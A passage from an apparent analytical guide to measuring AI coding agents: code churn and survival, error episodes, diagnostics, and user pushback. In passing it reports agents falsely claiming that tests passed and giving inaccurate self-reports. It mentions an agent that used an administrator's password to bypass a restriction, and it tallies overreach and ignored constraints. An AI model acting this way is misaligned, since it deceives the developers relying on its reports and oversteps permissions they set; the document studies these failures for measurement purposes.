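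That may be true, but the formula also makes collaborative sessions look cheaper. It divides the cost of the model alone by all committed lines, including those the human wrote, so the developer's lines lower the average while their time adds nothing to it. If the login session used $3 of tokens, it cost $1.50 per 100 committed lines, but $2.50 per 100 if only the agent's 120 lines are counted. The problem is clearest in human-only sessions, where the agent wrote none of the committed lines and the $1.33 paid for explanations and debugging. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their time figures also leave out coding that the developer does before or after the session.

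Any cost-per-line metric also rewards verbose code. Suppose two agents fix the same bug. The first writes 20 lines for $0.60, which is $3.00 per 100 lines. The second writes 200 lines for $2.00, which is $1.00 per 100 lines. The second agent's cost per line is a third of the first's, although its fix cost over three times as much and left the team with ten times as much code to maintain. If a third agent fixes the bug by deleting 40 lines and adding none, its cost per line is undefined.

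Cost per completed task is a fairer way to compare agents than cost per line, if the tasks are similar. Cost per line is still useful for noticing changes within one kind of work. For example, if the cost of 100 lines of test code doubles in a month, the increase is worth investigating.

### What happens to the code after merge

The analytics firm GitClear defined churn as the share of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them, according to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). GitClear examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn rose as AI assistants spread. This trend covers all code, so it cannot show whether the AI-written lines were the ones that changed.

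*Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) compares churn before and after individual projects began using generative AI. Churn fell in more projects than it rose, with a medium-to-large decrease in 49 repositories whether the researchers counted lines or files. They could not conclude that churn had generally increased. Their comparison still treats each project as a whole, so a change in the churn of human-written code could hide a change in the churn of generated code.

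Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. For each line, they recorded the first later commit that changed or deleted it, up to the end of 2025, which allowed at least five months of follow-up. They compared agent and human code within the same repositories because code is rewritten much more often in some projects than in others.

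By the end of the period, developers or agents had modified 24.1% of lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which the researchers group as supervised assistants. The figure was 34.5% for human code and 38.0% for Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous software engineer. These percentages give each pull request equal weight. The main result is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly agent and human lines change at any given moment after merge. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines change later. It was 0.76 for the supervised assistants and 0.95 for Devin, which is too close to 1 to count as a difference. Agent code therefore did not look disposable, contrary to the worry raised by GitClear's figures.

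#### Age, dead code and abandoned projects

The percentage of code that survives can be misleading because recent code has had less time to change. Rahman and colleagues use survival analysis, which corrects for this by counting each line only for the period in which it was observed.

Suppose a team merges 100 lines of agent-written code and 10 of them change within 30 days, so 90% survive the first month. Of the other 90 lines, 30 were merged too recently to have a second month of data. Among the remaining 60, 12 change in the second month, so 80% survive it. The estimated 60-day survival rate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Subtracting the 22 changed lines from the original 100 would give 78%, which is too high because it counts the 30 newest lines as having survived the second month.

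A harder problem is that code also survives when nobody touches it. Dead code, which the program never runs, may remain unchanged for years because it doesn't matter. In an abandoned project, every line survives. Rahman and colleagues excluded from their sample archived repositories and those with no releases or fewer than two contributors. This helps with abandoned projects, but active ones also contain files that nobody opens.

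They tried to predict which agent-written code would change. A model given the code itself scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler model that used only the file's size and recent changes scored 0.78. Whether a line survives seems to depend heavily on how often its file changes. If a team assigns its agent to files that rarely change, the agent's code will last longer for that reason alone. Comparing agent and human lines within files of similar size and activity reduces this distortion.

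#### How the method can decide the answer

Other studies of merged agent code have reached conflicting conclusions, and the same three researchers investigated why in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). They reanalysed their own data in 88 ways, each a combination of defensible choices. Some of the choices made a large difference:

| Choice | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
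| Follow a line by its number or by its identity | 35.9% of recorded modifications were real with line numbers, against 98.7% with identity |
| Include or remove generated and third-party files | The hazard ratio for agent code was about 0.4 with them and 0.9 without |
| Count by line, by pull request or by block of code | Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, 1.19 or 1.56 |
| Treat lines as independent or group them by repository | Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of 22 analyses, or in 3 |

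A line's number changes whenever someone inserts code above it, so tracking lines by number counts unchanged lines as modified. Generated files also distort the result because running a build can replace thousands of their lines at once. Most of the generated-file lines in this dataset belonged to a single bundled file in a human pull request, which made human code look short-lived.

Counting by line can give a very different result from counting by pull request, because a few pull requests are enormous. One pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and hardly any of those lines changed. *Will It Survive?* gives the example of an invented repository in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines and 99 others add 10 each. If someone reformats the large one a week later, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the pull requests have. An analyst should report both the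 share of lines and the share of pull requests that changed.

The result for supervised assistants was fairly robust. In 42 of 44 analyses, the assistants' code changed later than human code, though not always significantly, and Copilot accounted for most of the effect. For Devin, Rahman and colleagues found no difference within repositories, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code. With so few, the analysis could detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13, so it could have missed Devin's code changing at twice the human rate.

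They also reran the designs of five other studies and could shift each headline result by changing one choice, except where their data lacked the outcome a study had measured. A company that calculates churn with only one method should therefore try a second before drawing conclusions about an agent.

Developers also change code to add features, so a modified line isn't necessarily a bad one. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four modifications fixed a defect, in both agent and human code. The reasons for modifications are easy to misclassify. In the earlier study, an initial version of the keyword search treated "auth" as a sign of security work. It matched "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their commit messages, so agent code appeared to receive far more preventive maintenance than it did.

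Human developers wrote 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. A team that counts the hours an agent saves in writing code should therefore also count the hours people later spend modifying it.

### More code does not mean more software

An agent can score well on retention while producing code that adds little to the finished product. Demirer and colleagues examined this using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed. Matching with the previous year's developers avoids comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately.

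Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone on assigned tasks brought it to 180%. The effect shrank at each step towards finished software:

| Output | Multiple of previous level, with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
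| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A team that measured lines would conclude that its developers had become 17 times as productive, whereas releases rose by only 30%.

Developers were not assigned tools at random, and someone might adopt an agent just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. Commits rose by 109% after developers adopted agents that work alongside them, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of that increase.

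The 180% is also an average of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as one who goes from 50 to 150. The gains were largest among the developers who had been least active. For agents working alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active quarter, so a company's total output would probably rise by less than 180%.

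Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They model each stage as combining the output of the previous stage, *A*, with human effort, *H*. Their estimates imply that neither can easily replace the other. If both have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, the stage produces:

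(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *A* and *H* are both 1, the result is 1. Doubling *A* raises the result to only 1.21, and no increase in *A* can raise it above 1.26 while *H* stays the same. On this account, faster code generation adds little once reviewers are the bottleneck.

The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because a project that ships every month may put more into each release, in which case the 30% understates the gain. Demirer and colleagues therefore also tracked the use of new apps in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen overall since the middle of 2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The data cannot show whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and it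 excludes the internal software that many companies build.

For a company's internal tools, a comparable check is to count the features staff use, or the requests the team has closed and not had to reopen. If those counts stay flat while the agent's committed lines triple, the extra code has not yet helped anyone much.

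## Interpreting tool errors, retries and code diagnostics

Committed code shows little about what went wrong while the agent was working, but the log records failed commands, rejected edits and broken tests. Many of these events are not the agent's fault, and some are not faults at all, so their total is not the agent's error rate. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, which describes how the company behind the Cursor code editor uses tool error rates, Heule and Katz treat a rise as a sign that something may be wrong, not as a direct measure of whether the agent did a good job. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), where agents carried out tasks in business software, tool calls failed about as often in successful tasks as in failed ones.

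### Sorting errors by cause

| Class | Example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | An edit request with no file name | The model, or the software that parses its output |
| Environment fault | The test runner is not installed | The machine, the network or an outside service |
| Refused permission | The user declines a `git push` | A limit set by a person or a rule |
| Failed build | A type error stops compilation | The agent's code, or code that was already broken |
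| Failed test | A login test returns the wrong page | The bug under repair, a new bug or a bad test |
| Static-analysis finding | An import does not resolve | The agent's code, or a package not yet installed |

The type of error in a log doesn't establish what caused it. In *AgentLens* (2026), 20 of 21 reviews of the model Kimi K2.6 reported malformed tool calls, and 15 described the agent resending almost the same call after the error message had listed the missing fields. *AgentLens* attributes this pattern to a bug in the tool parser of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models, although it looks like a weakness in the model.

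The harness can also cause errors by forbidding something the model often does. Kiro, the coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), restricted the `cd` command, which changes the working folder. The restriction affected 18% of sessions, according to Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*. The developers made the harness rewrite the command automatically and projected that the failures would almost disappear. An analyst who didn't know about the fix could attribute such a drop to a better model.

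Cursor's developers classify errors by cause, separating the model's mistakes from outages at outside providers, cancellations by the user and timeouts. They treat any error they can't classify as a bug in the harness. Some causes are still unclear. For example, a search may time out because the tool is slow or because the model wrote an inefficient query for a huge codebase. Heule and Katz compare the rate of such errors with the normal rate for the same tool and model. The tool matters because different tools fail in different ways. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), missing files or paths caused 59.5% of failed calls to file tools but only 27.3% of failed shell calls.

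To judge how an agent responded to an error, an analyst also has to label what it should have done next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) uses four labels. After a transient error, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. After a fixable error, such as an empty field, it should correct the call. After an unrecoverable error, such as a denied permission, it should stop and tell the user. The fourth label, ambiguous, covers errors where the right action depends on the context, such as a missing file.

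### Failing tests and zero exit codes

A command returns an exit code when it finishes, usually zero for success and another number for failure. Woo and colleagues rightly class a non-zero code as ambiguous. In the earlier login fix, the first failed test run confirmed the bug and gave the agent a way to check its repair. The second run had fewer failures, which was evidence of progress. The search program `grep` also returns a non-zero code when it finds no match, which may be the result the agent wanted.

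Treating every failure as a sign of trouble can make an agent perform worse. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) tested prompts that told agents to reconsider after failed actions. In one case the testing tool pytest was missing. The agent installed it when run without the prompts, but with them it first tried to write alternative code and installed pytest only after further failures.

A zero exit code can be just as misleading. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one run, the agent tried to find a code repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. The first error message came 21 steps later, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. The original command had probably returned zero. If its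 search found nothing, `cd` would have treated the current folder as its destination and succeeded.

Agents often shorten long output with a command such as `npm test | tail -20`, which shows only the last 20 lines. By default, the shell reports the exit code of `tail`, not of the tests, so the log can record a failed test run as a success.

Even tests that really pass may miss the problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found 12 bugs that none of 19 agents had solved, though each needed only a small fix. The best agents' fixes compiled and passed the agents' own tests. In one case, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent edited four display files to prevent the doubling, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure.

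### Coding an error episode

Because single events are so ambiguous, a better unit is the error episode, which consists of a failure and everything the agent does about it. An analyst can code an episode in five steps:

1. **First failure.** Record the call, its error class and the right next action. Leave out expected failures, such as a test run that reproduces a reported bug. If an earlier mistake caused the failure, record where it happened.
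2. **Diagnosis.** Note whether the agent looked for the cause before trying again, for example by opening a file or checking a setting.
3. **Retry.** For each new attempt, note whether the agent repeated the call, corrected it or took another route.
4. **Ending.** Mark recovery if the agent achieved what the failed call was for, and abandonment if it gave up while a permitted route remained. Mark a correct stop if no such route existed, and an interruption if the user or the end of the session cut the episode short.
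5. **Final check.** Note whether a relevant test or build ran after the last edit, and whether it passed.

Suppose the login tests won't start because the test runner is missing. The agent reads the project's package list, installs the packages and runs the tests again. The tests now start, but two fail. The agent has recovered from the error because the failed call was an attempt to run the tests, and they now run, although the login bug remains. If the agent then edits auth.ts and stops, it hasn't rerun the tests to check the edit.

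The first step is to look for earlier mistakes, because the log may show no error until long after the agent has gone wrong. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent typically made the decisive mistake around step 7, but the first visible sign of failure came around step 16.

Simple text-matching rules can do part of the labelling. Mehtiyev and Assunção reduce each run to a string written with 13 symbols, which combine what the agent did with how the environment responded. `P` is a clean edit, `Pr` another edit to the same file, `Vf` a failed test run and `Vp` a passing one. Without the file reads, the original login fix would be `Vf P Vf Pr Vp`. A program can then find every run with no `Vp` after the last edit, although somebody still has to read a sample to catch weakened tests. Zhao and colleagues had a language model draft their labels, and two people then reviewed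 each failed run. The reviewers' agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Recovery, repetition and verification

The coded episodes yield three rates. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Metric | Count | Divide by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Episodes that ended in recovery | All episodes with a permitted way forward | 63 / 90 = 70% |
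| Repeated-error rate | Retries that made the same call and got the same error | All retries, except after transient errors | 30 / 120 = 25% |
| Verified-completion rate | Turns in which a relevant check passed after the last edit | Turns in which the agent changed code and reported that it had finished | 130 / 200 = 65% |

The recovery rate excludes refused permissions because an agent may "recover" from a refusal by bypassing the restriction without authorization. For example, the agent that used an administrator's password to get its tests to pass would have counted as recovering. Interrupted episodes stay in the denominator because excluding them would inflate the rate for an agent whose users often had to step in.

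A high recovery rate does not mean that the agent finishes its tasks. In *LH-Bench* (2026), three agents turned interface designs into web pages, and a language model extracted the errors and recoveries from the transcripts:

| Agent | Errors | Recovered | Runs deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 273 | 74.0% | 21 of 34 |
| Claude Code | 152 | 71.1% | 27 of 32 |
| Gemini CLI | 165 | 63.6% | 30 of 30 |

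The agent that recovered from the largest share of its errors deployed its work least often. Recovery rates also varied by type of error. The agents recovered from all 11 build errors and 30 of 33 syntax errors, but only one of six configuration errors. An agent that makes many syntax errors could therefore have a better recovery rate than one that makes few, so comparing agents within each type of error is safer.

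Faults in the editor or the tools can also prevent an agent from recovering. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that sends corrections to coding agents when they go wrong. Such faults explained 19% of the cases in which the agent still did not recover.

The repeated-error rate excludes transient errors because repeating the call after one is usually correct, and many models do so too rarely. Woo and colleagues tested six open models in one size range, and five of them repeated the call after at most 37% of transient errors. They add that a timeout does not prove that an operation failed. If a database update went through before the connection dropped, repeating it could apply the change twice.

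Evidence that an agent checked its work should come from the tool results rather than the agent's summary, because agents sometimes falsely claim that tests passed. The verified completion rate measures how often agents checked their work, but the plotting bug shows that checked work can still be wrong.

Episodes that end badly also differ in how long the agent kept trying. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) made a tool fail temporarily in 816 runs. In ten, the agent gave up and returned an empty patch, although the fault lasted only two calls. The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied usually kept going too long. Of the runs that were beyond saving, only 18% stopped soon afterwards. In another 24%, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, so an analyst should report episode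 length alongside the recovery rate.

### Tool failures in the Copilot traces

Liu and colleagues report that tools fail in 9% of Copilot turns and that the resulting retry loops increase compute up to fourfold, but both figures need careful interpretation.

The 9% probably does not cover every turn with a failed call. Liu and colleagues grouped turns by their pattern of work, and the headline figure appears to describe the 9.1% they classed as long loops with failures. In the paper's other figures, terminal commands and builds made up about 22% of tool calls and succeeded only about 73% of the time. With an average of 7.6 tool calls per turn, they alone would produce about 0.45 failed calls per turn. If only 9% of turns contained a failure, those turns would have to average about five failed commands or builds each.

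The fourfold figure comes from the group of long turns, where a typical turn makes 36 model calls. Liu and colleagues describe this as four times the median, but they also give a median of 4.5 calls for all turns, which would make it eight times. Neither multiple is an estimate of how many calls a failure adds. They grouped turns by number of model calls, so turns in this group are long partly by definition. Long turns also have more chances to fail, and a hard task can cause both the length and the failures. An analyst could estimate the effect of a failure by pairing turns that look alike until a call fails in one and succeeds in the other, then comparing how many calls follow.

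The 95th-percentile duration of failed terminal commands was 48 times that of successful ones. Failed builds typically added seven to eight times as many tokens to the prompt as successful ones, because compilers print long error reports.

#### From turns to sessions

If 9% of turns contain a failure, the share of sessions with at least one failure is higher, because a session has several turns. If failures are independent, the chance that a session of *n* turns has at least one is 1 − 0.91ⁿ. This is about 25% for three turns, the median length of a Copilot session, and about 43% for six turns, which is close to the mean.

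Even if turns failed independently, 43% would overstate the share of sessions containing a failure, because sessions vary in length. If half the sessions had one turn and half had eleven, the mean would still be six, but only 37% of sessions would contain a failure. Each extra turn adds less to the risk than the one before, so the long sessions don't offset the short ones.

Failures in different turns are also unlikely to be independent. A missing package or a broken network can affect every turn until somebody fixes it, and a difficult task remains difficult from one turn to the next. Earlier failures can also cause later ones. Heule and Katz warn that errors left in the conversation make the model's later decisions worse. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment on small models in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54.

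When failures cluster in this way, the same number of failed turns affects fewer sessions. Suppose a fifth of sessions have a faulty environment in which 37% of turns fail, while 2% of turns fail in the other sessions. The overall rate is still 9%.

| Turns in session | Independent failures | Clustered failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 43% | 28% |

If every turn failed in a few sessions and none failed in the rest, only 9% of sessions would be affected. An analyst whose records link turns to sessions should therefore count the affected sessions instead of using the formula.

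### What Kiro's diagnostics can show

Kiro's agents can check code as they write it with a diagnostics tool, which reports the findings of static analysers installed in the developer's editor. AWS published an analysis of these checks, *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?*, in August 2026, as the Japanese technology site @IT reported. It covers about 1.5 million conversations and 406,000 diagnostic calls by Amazon staff between January and June 2026. The analysis included seven models, all versions of Claude.

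| Model | Conversations with a check | Errors per checked file |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 7.65% | 3.01 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.74% | 2.90 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13.89% | 1.29 |
| Opus 4.5 | 14.58% | 1.74 |
| Opus 4.6 | 22.26% | 1.21 |
| Opus 4.7 | 10.15% | 1.82 |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.85% | 1.21 |

Errors per checked file fell by 57% across the Sonnet versions, but fell, rose and fell again across the Opus versions. AWS concludes that the agents are improving but says it can't credit the models alone, because Kiro's prompts and other components also changed during the six months.

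#### Files the agent chose to check

In most conversations the model never called the tool, so the averages cover only the files it checked. Suppose an agent writes 20 difficult files with four errors each and 80 easy ones with an average of half an error. The true average is 1.2 errors per file. If the agent checks only the difficult files, the recorded average is 4.0. If a new version writes identical code but checks everything, the recorded average falls to 1.2, and the agent appears to make 70% fewer errors.

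Something like this could explain part of the Sonnet result, since Sonnet 4.6 checked its code in five times as many conversations as Sonnet 4.5. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Opus 4.8 ran checks in half as many conversations as Opus 4.6 and had the same average. The average also hardly changed between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, although the checking rate fell by nearly two-thirds.

Two other behaviors could lower the average even if the code is no better. Newer models tend to check more files per call, and the agent may have barely edited some of the extra files. Models also check files again after repairing them. In AWS's example, the tool finds three errors in a file, the agent fixes them, and a second check finds none. If both checks count, the average for that file is 1.5. AWS does not say how it counts repeated checks.

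In a separate post on the tool, Kiro reports that agents call diagnostics about four times as often when working from a written specification as in free-form chat. A shift from chat to specifications would therefore also change which files enter the average.

AWS argues that an agent's calls to code analysers are "strictly more informative" about a model's ability than an analysis of its finished code, because they show whether the model finds and repairs its own errors. The calls do show this, but only for conversations in which the agent ran a check. To compare the quality of the code itself, a team should run the same analysers on a random sample of all finished files, including those the agent never checked.

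#### The strength of the detector

An error rate also depends on how many errors the detector can find. AWS compared languages using Opus 4.6, the model with the most data:

| Language | Files with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Java | 26.7% |
| Rust | 15.1% |
| C++ | 12.2% |
| TypeScript | 8.6% |
| Python | 4.0% |
| JavaScript | 1.6% |

The analysers for Java and JavaScript differ, though the agent may well find Java harder too. Java's tools report mismatched types before a program runs. Plain JavaScript has few type rules, so many mistakes appear only when the code runs. If 30% of files in each language contained a mistake, and the analysers caught 89% of the faulty Java files and 5% of the faulty JavaScript files, the recorded rates would be 26.7% and 1.5%, almost exactly what AWS found. AWS attributes JavaScript's low rate to weak analysis. TypeScript, which adds type checking to JavaScript,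 has a rate five times as high.

The same problem arises within a language when a team adopts stricter rules, since the number of errors can jump while the code stays the same. An analyst should record the analysers and their settings with each result.

Averages can also hide opposite changes in different kinds of files. Opus 4.6 and 4.8 both averaged 1.21 errors per file, but Opus 4.8 had fewer errors than 4.6 in ordinary source files (0.81 against 0.96) and many more in test files (6.00 against 3.64).

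### Which features of a run predict success

The length of a run is an unreliable sign of failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks, and every agent took more steps when it failed, with increases of 14% to 112%. But hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. When the researchers compared different agents on the same task, the result reversed, and successful runs averaged 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. However, the agents that succeed on a task tend to be the stronger ones, and they may take more steps because they work more thoroughly. The pattern also varies between models. In *TensorBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 made 115 tool calls on failed tasks and 66 on successful ones, while Claude 4.7 averaged 69 on both.

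How an agent uses its steps is more informative. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation), as did those that used more of their steps for tests and other checks (0.50). Agents that used more of their first ten steps for editing solved fewer tasks (−0.78). However, one agent solved 78% of tasks with almost no checking.

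These correlations come from comparing different agents, not different runs of the same agent. Better models may both read more and write better code, so forcing a weak agent to read for longer might not help. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could stop runs in which the agent starts editing too early. However, they found that each agent starts its runs in much the same way whatever the size of the fix. An agent that always edits at once does so in its successful runs too, so it would be hard to use the monitor to distinguish those from its failed runs.

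Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). When these signals appeared, agents acted on at least one in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones.

The size of that gap is partly due to the method, since the researchers counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. Successful runs never reach that point, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In failed runs, the point typically came one step after the decisive mistake, often before any error was visible. A fairer test would give both groups the same number of steps after the first signal.

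Predicting failure during a run is much harder than explaining it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the first part of each run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. The model identified 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when all it had about the task was the name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements.

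## Measuring corrections, interruptions and approvals

A developer can be unhappy with an agent even when all its commands succeed, and tool error counts don't show this. Users' follow-up messages, interruptions and approvals are better evidence of what they think of the agent's work. These events are easy to count, but users also redirect agents that made no mistake and let many mistakes pass without comment.

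### Coding the five events

| Event | Definition | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback | After a turn, the user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that it failed | The next user message, read with what the agent had just done |
| Interruption | The user stops the agent before the turn ends | The marker that the harness adds when a user halts a request |
| Clarification request | The agent asks for information or a decision before continuing | A call to a question tool, or a question at the end of a reply |
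| Approval | A person permits a particular tool call | A permission decision made by a person |
| Automatic approval | A rule, script or setting permits a tool call without asking anyone | A permission decision from any other source |

Measuring pushback takes the most interpretation. For *SWE-chat*, an LLM judge labelled each prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback, based on the conversation up to that point. "Undo that" is a rejection and "I get a 404 now" is a failure report. "Why did you use a list here?" counts as no pushback, although some developers would mean it as a complaint.

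Two people who applied this rubric to 90 prompts agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a prompt contained pushback. Baumann and colleagues chose a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the judge because it was much cheaper than the most accurate one. It matched the agreed human labels on only 79 of 100 prompts. An analyst can use a hand-labelled sample to correct an overall rate for such errors, but shouldn't rely on the label of any single prompt.

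Interruptions are easy to find, but some waste more work than others. In one *SWE-chat* session, a user asked the agent to update a README file and it began running installation commands, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Other users stop the agent just as it finishes planning. The tool call that ends Claude Code's planning mode was the last one in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Stopping an agent before it has changed any code wastes much less work than stopping it halfway through an edit, so the analyst should record the last tool call with each interruption.

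The first prompt in a session cannot be pushback, because the agent has not done anything yet. If a user sends three prompts and objects in the second and third, the pushback rate is 67% of all prompts but 100% of the prompts that could have been pushback. No user message follows the agent's last turn, so that turn belongs under "no response recorded" rather than among the turns the user accepted.

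An automatic approval rate also needs a stated unit, such as tool calls or sessions. A standing rule that lets the agent read files could make 80% of a session's tool calls automatic even if the developer approves every edit by hand. The share of sessions in which nothing needed manual approval is more informative.

### A change of mind or an agent error

The *SWE-chat* rubric counts both "on second thought, skip the tests" and "I said X not Y" as corrections, although the user changed their mind in the first case and the agent missed an instruction in the second. The pushback rate therefore measures how often users redirect the agent for any reason.

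To separate the reasons, an analyst can compare the agent's work with the instructions as they stood when it acted:

- **Agent error.** The work broke an instruction that the user had already given, or it didn't function.
- **Change of mind.** The work met the instruction, and the user now wants something else.
- **Unclear request.** The instruction allowed several readings, and the agent chose one the user didn't want.
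- **Missing fact.** The user supplies information that the agent lacked. If the fact was in the repository, the agent could have looked it up.
- **Cannot tell.** The transcript doesn't contain enough evidence.

If a user asks for a login page and the agent centres the form, "Put it on the left" clarifies an unclear request. "I told you to put it on the left" suggests an agent error, but the analyst should check the log for the earlier instruction, because users sometimes misremember what they typed.

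Few interruptions appear to come from users changing their minds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to group a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users changed their requirements in only 5%. In another 14%, they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, neither of which is a complaint. The largest group is the hardest to interpret because it mixes agent errors with facts that the agent may have had no way of knowing.

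Baumann and colleagues found something similar at the session level. Their judge labelled the user as changing goals midway in 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of other sessions. This label covers only changes to the overall goal, so it would not apply to a user who kept revising the colour of a button.

### How often users and agents stop the work

In *SWE-chat*'s Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on 45.7% of turns and interrupted 4.5%. The judge labelled only prompts that were not interruptions, so no turn is counted twice and the two figures add up to 50.2%. Claude Code asked for clarification on about 3% of turns. All three rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

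Anthropic has data on all interactive use of Claude Code, and its results differ in several places:

| | Baumann and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to September 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Users | Open-source developers who publish their logs | All interactive users |
| Interruptions | 4.5% of turns | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones |
| Clarification requests | Less frequent than interruptions | More frequent than interruptions |
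| Median turn | About 20 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| 99.9th-percentile turn | 55 minutes | Over 45 minutes at its peak |

Baumann and colleagues call the gap in clarification requests surprising. It probably arises partly because the studies counted different things. Anthropic lists a broad range of reasons why Claude stops. The most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with Claude Code's question tool, `AskUserQuestion`. Their dataset contains 8,601 calls to it and about 229,000 prompts, or fewer than four calls per hundred prompts. That would fit a rate of 3% if they counted only these calls, but it doesn't prove they did. An agent that ends its reply with "Should I update the admin page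 too?" makes no such call, so the turn would look finished under that method.

The mix of work may also matter. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The median turn in *SWE-chat* is shorter, so its requests may be smaller, which would lead to fewer questions. A team can find out how much the definition matters by applying both definitions to the same hundred transcripts.

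#### Automatic approval and experience

Claude Code's default settings require users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

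This is plausible, but the two rates are connected. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if users objected to the same actions as before. Adding refusals to interruptions would give a fairer measure of how often people intervene.

Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. People who got poor results from the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. To learn whether experience changes how people supervise the agent, an analyst should follow the same users over time and compare their behaviour on similar tasks.

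Turn length is even weaker evidence of trust. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Longer turns can mean that users assign more ambitious work, but a faster model would finish the same work in shorter turns even if users supervised the model no more closely.

### Seven forms of failure

Pushback rates measure how often users object, but not what they object to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. About 14,800 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and the rest from an early release of *SWE-chat*. The sessions include agents built into code editors and agents that run on the command line.

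GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant. It was told to record an episode only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the conversation, and to support each one with quotations. After a second pass, 16,118 episodes remained. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because an episode can take more than one form.

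| Form of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | 38.33% | The agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | The developer asks for pagination and gets endless scrolling |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | The agent reports ten out of ten tasks complete, and the feature then fails on a missing database column |
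| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | A new test expects 1961 where the function returns 1936 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blames a stale cache for errors in the project's own files |
| Overreach | 10.20% | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape format, and the agent changes the format |
| Execution error | 2.87% | The agent joins two commands with a symbol that the shell doesn't accept |

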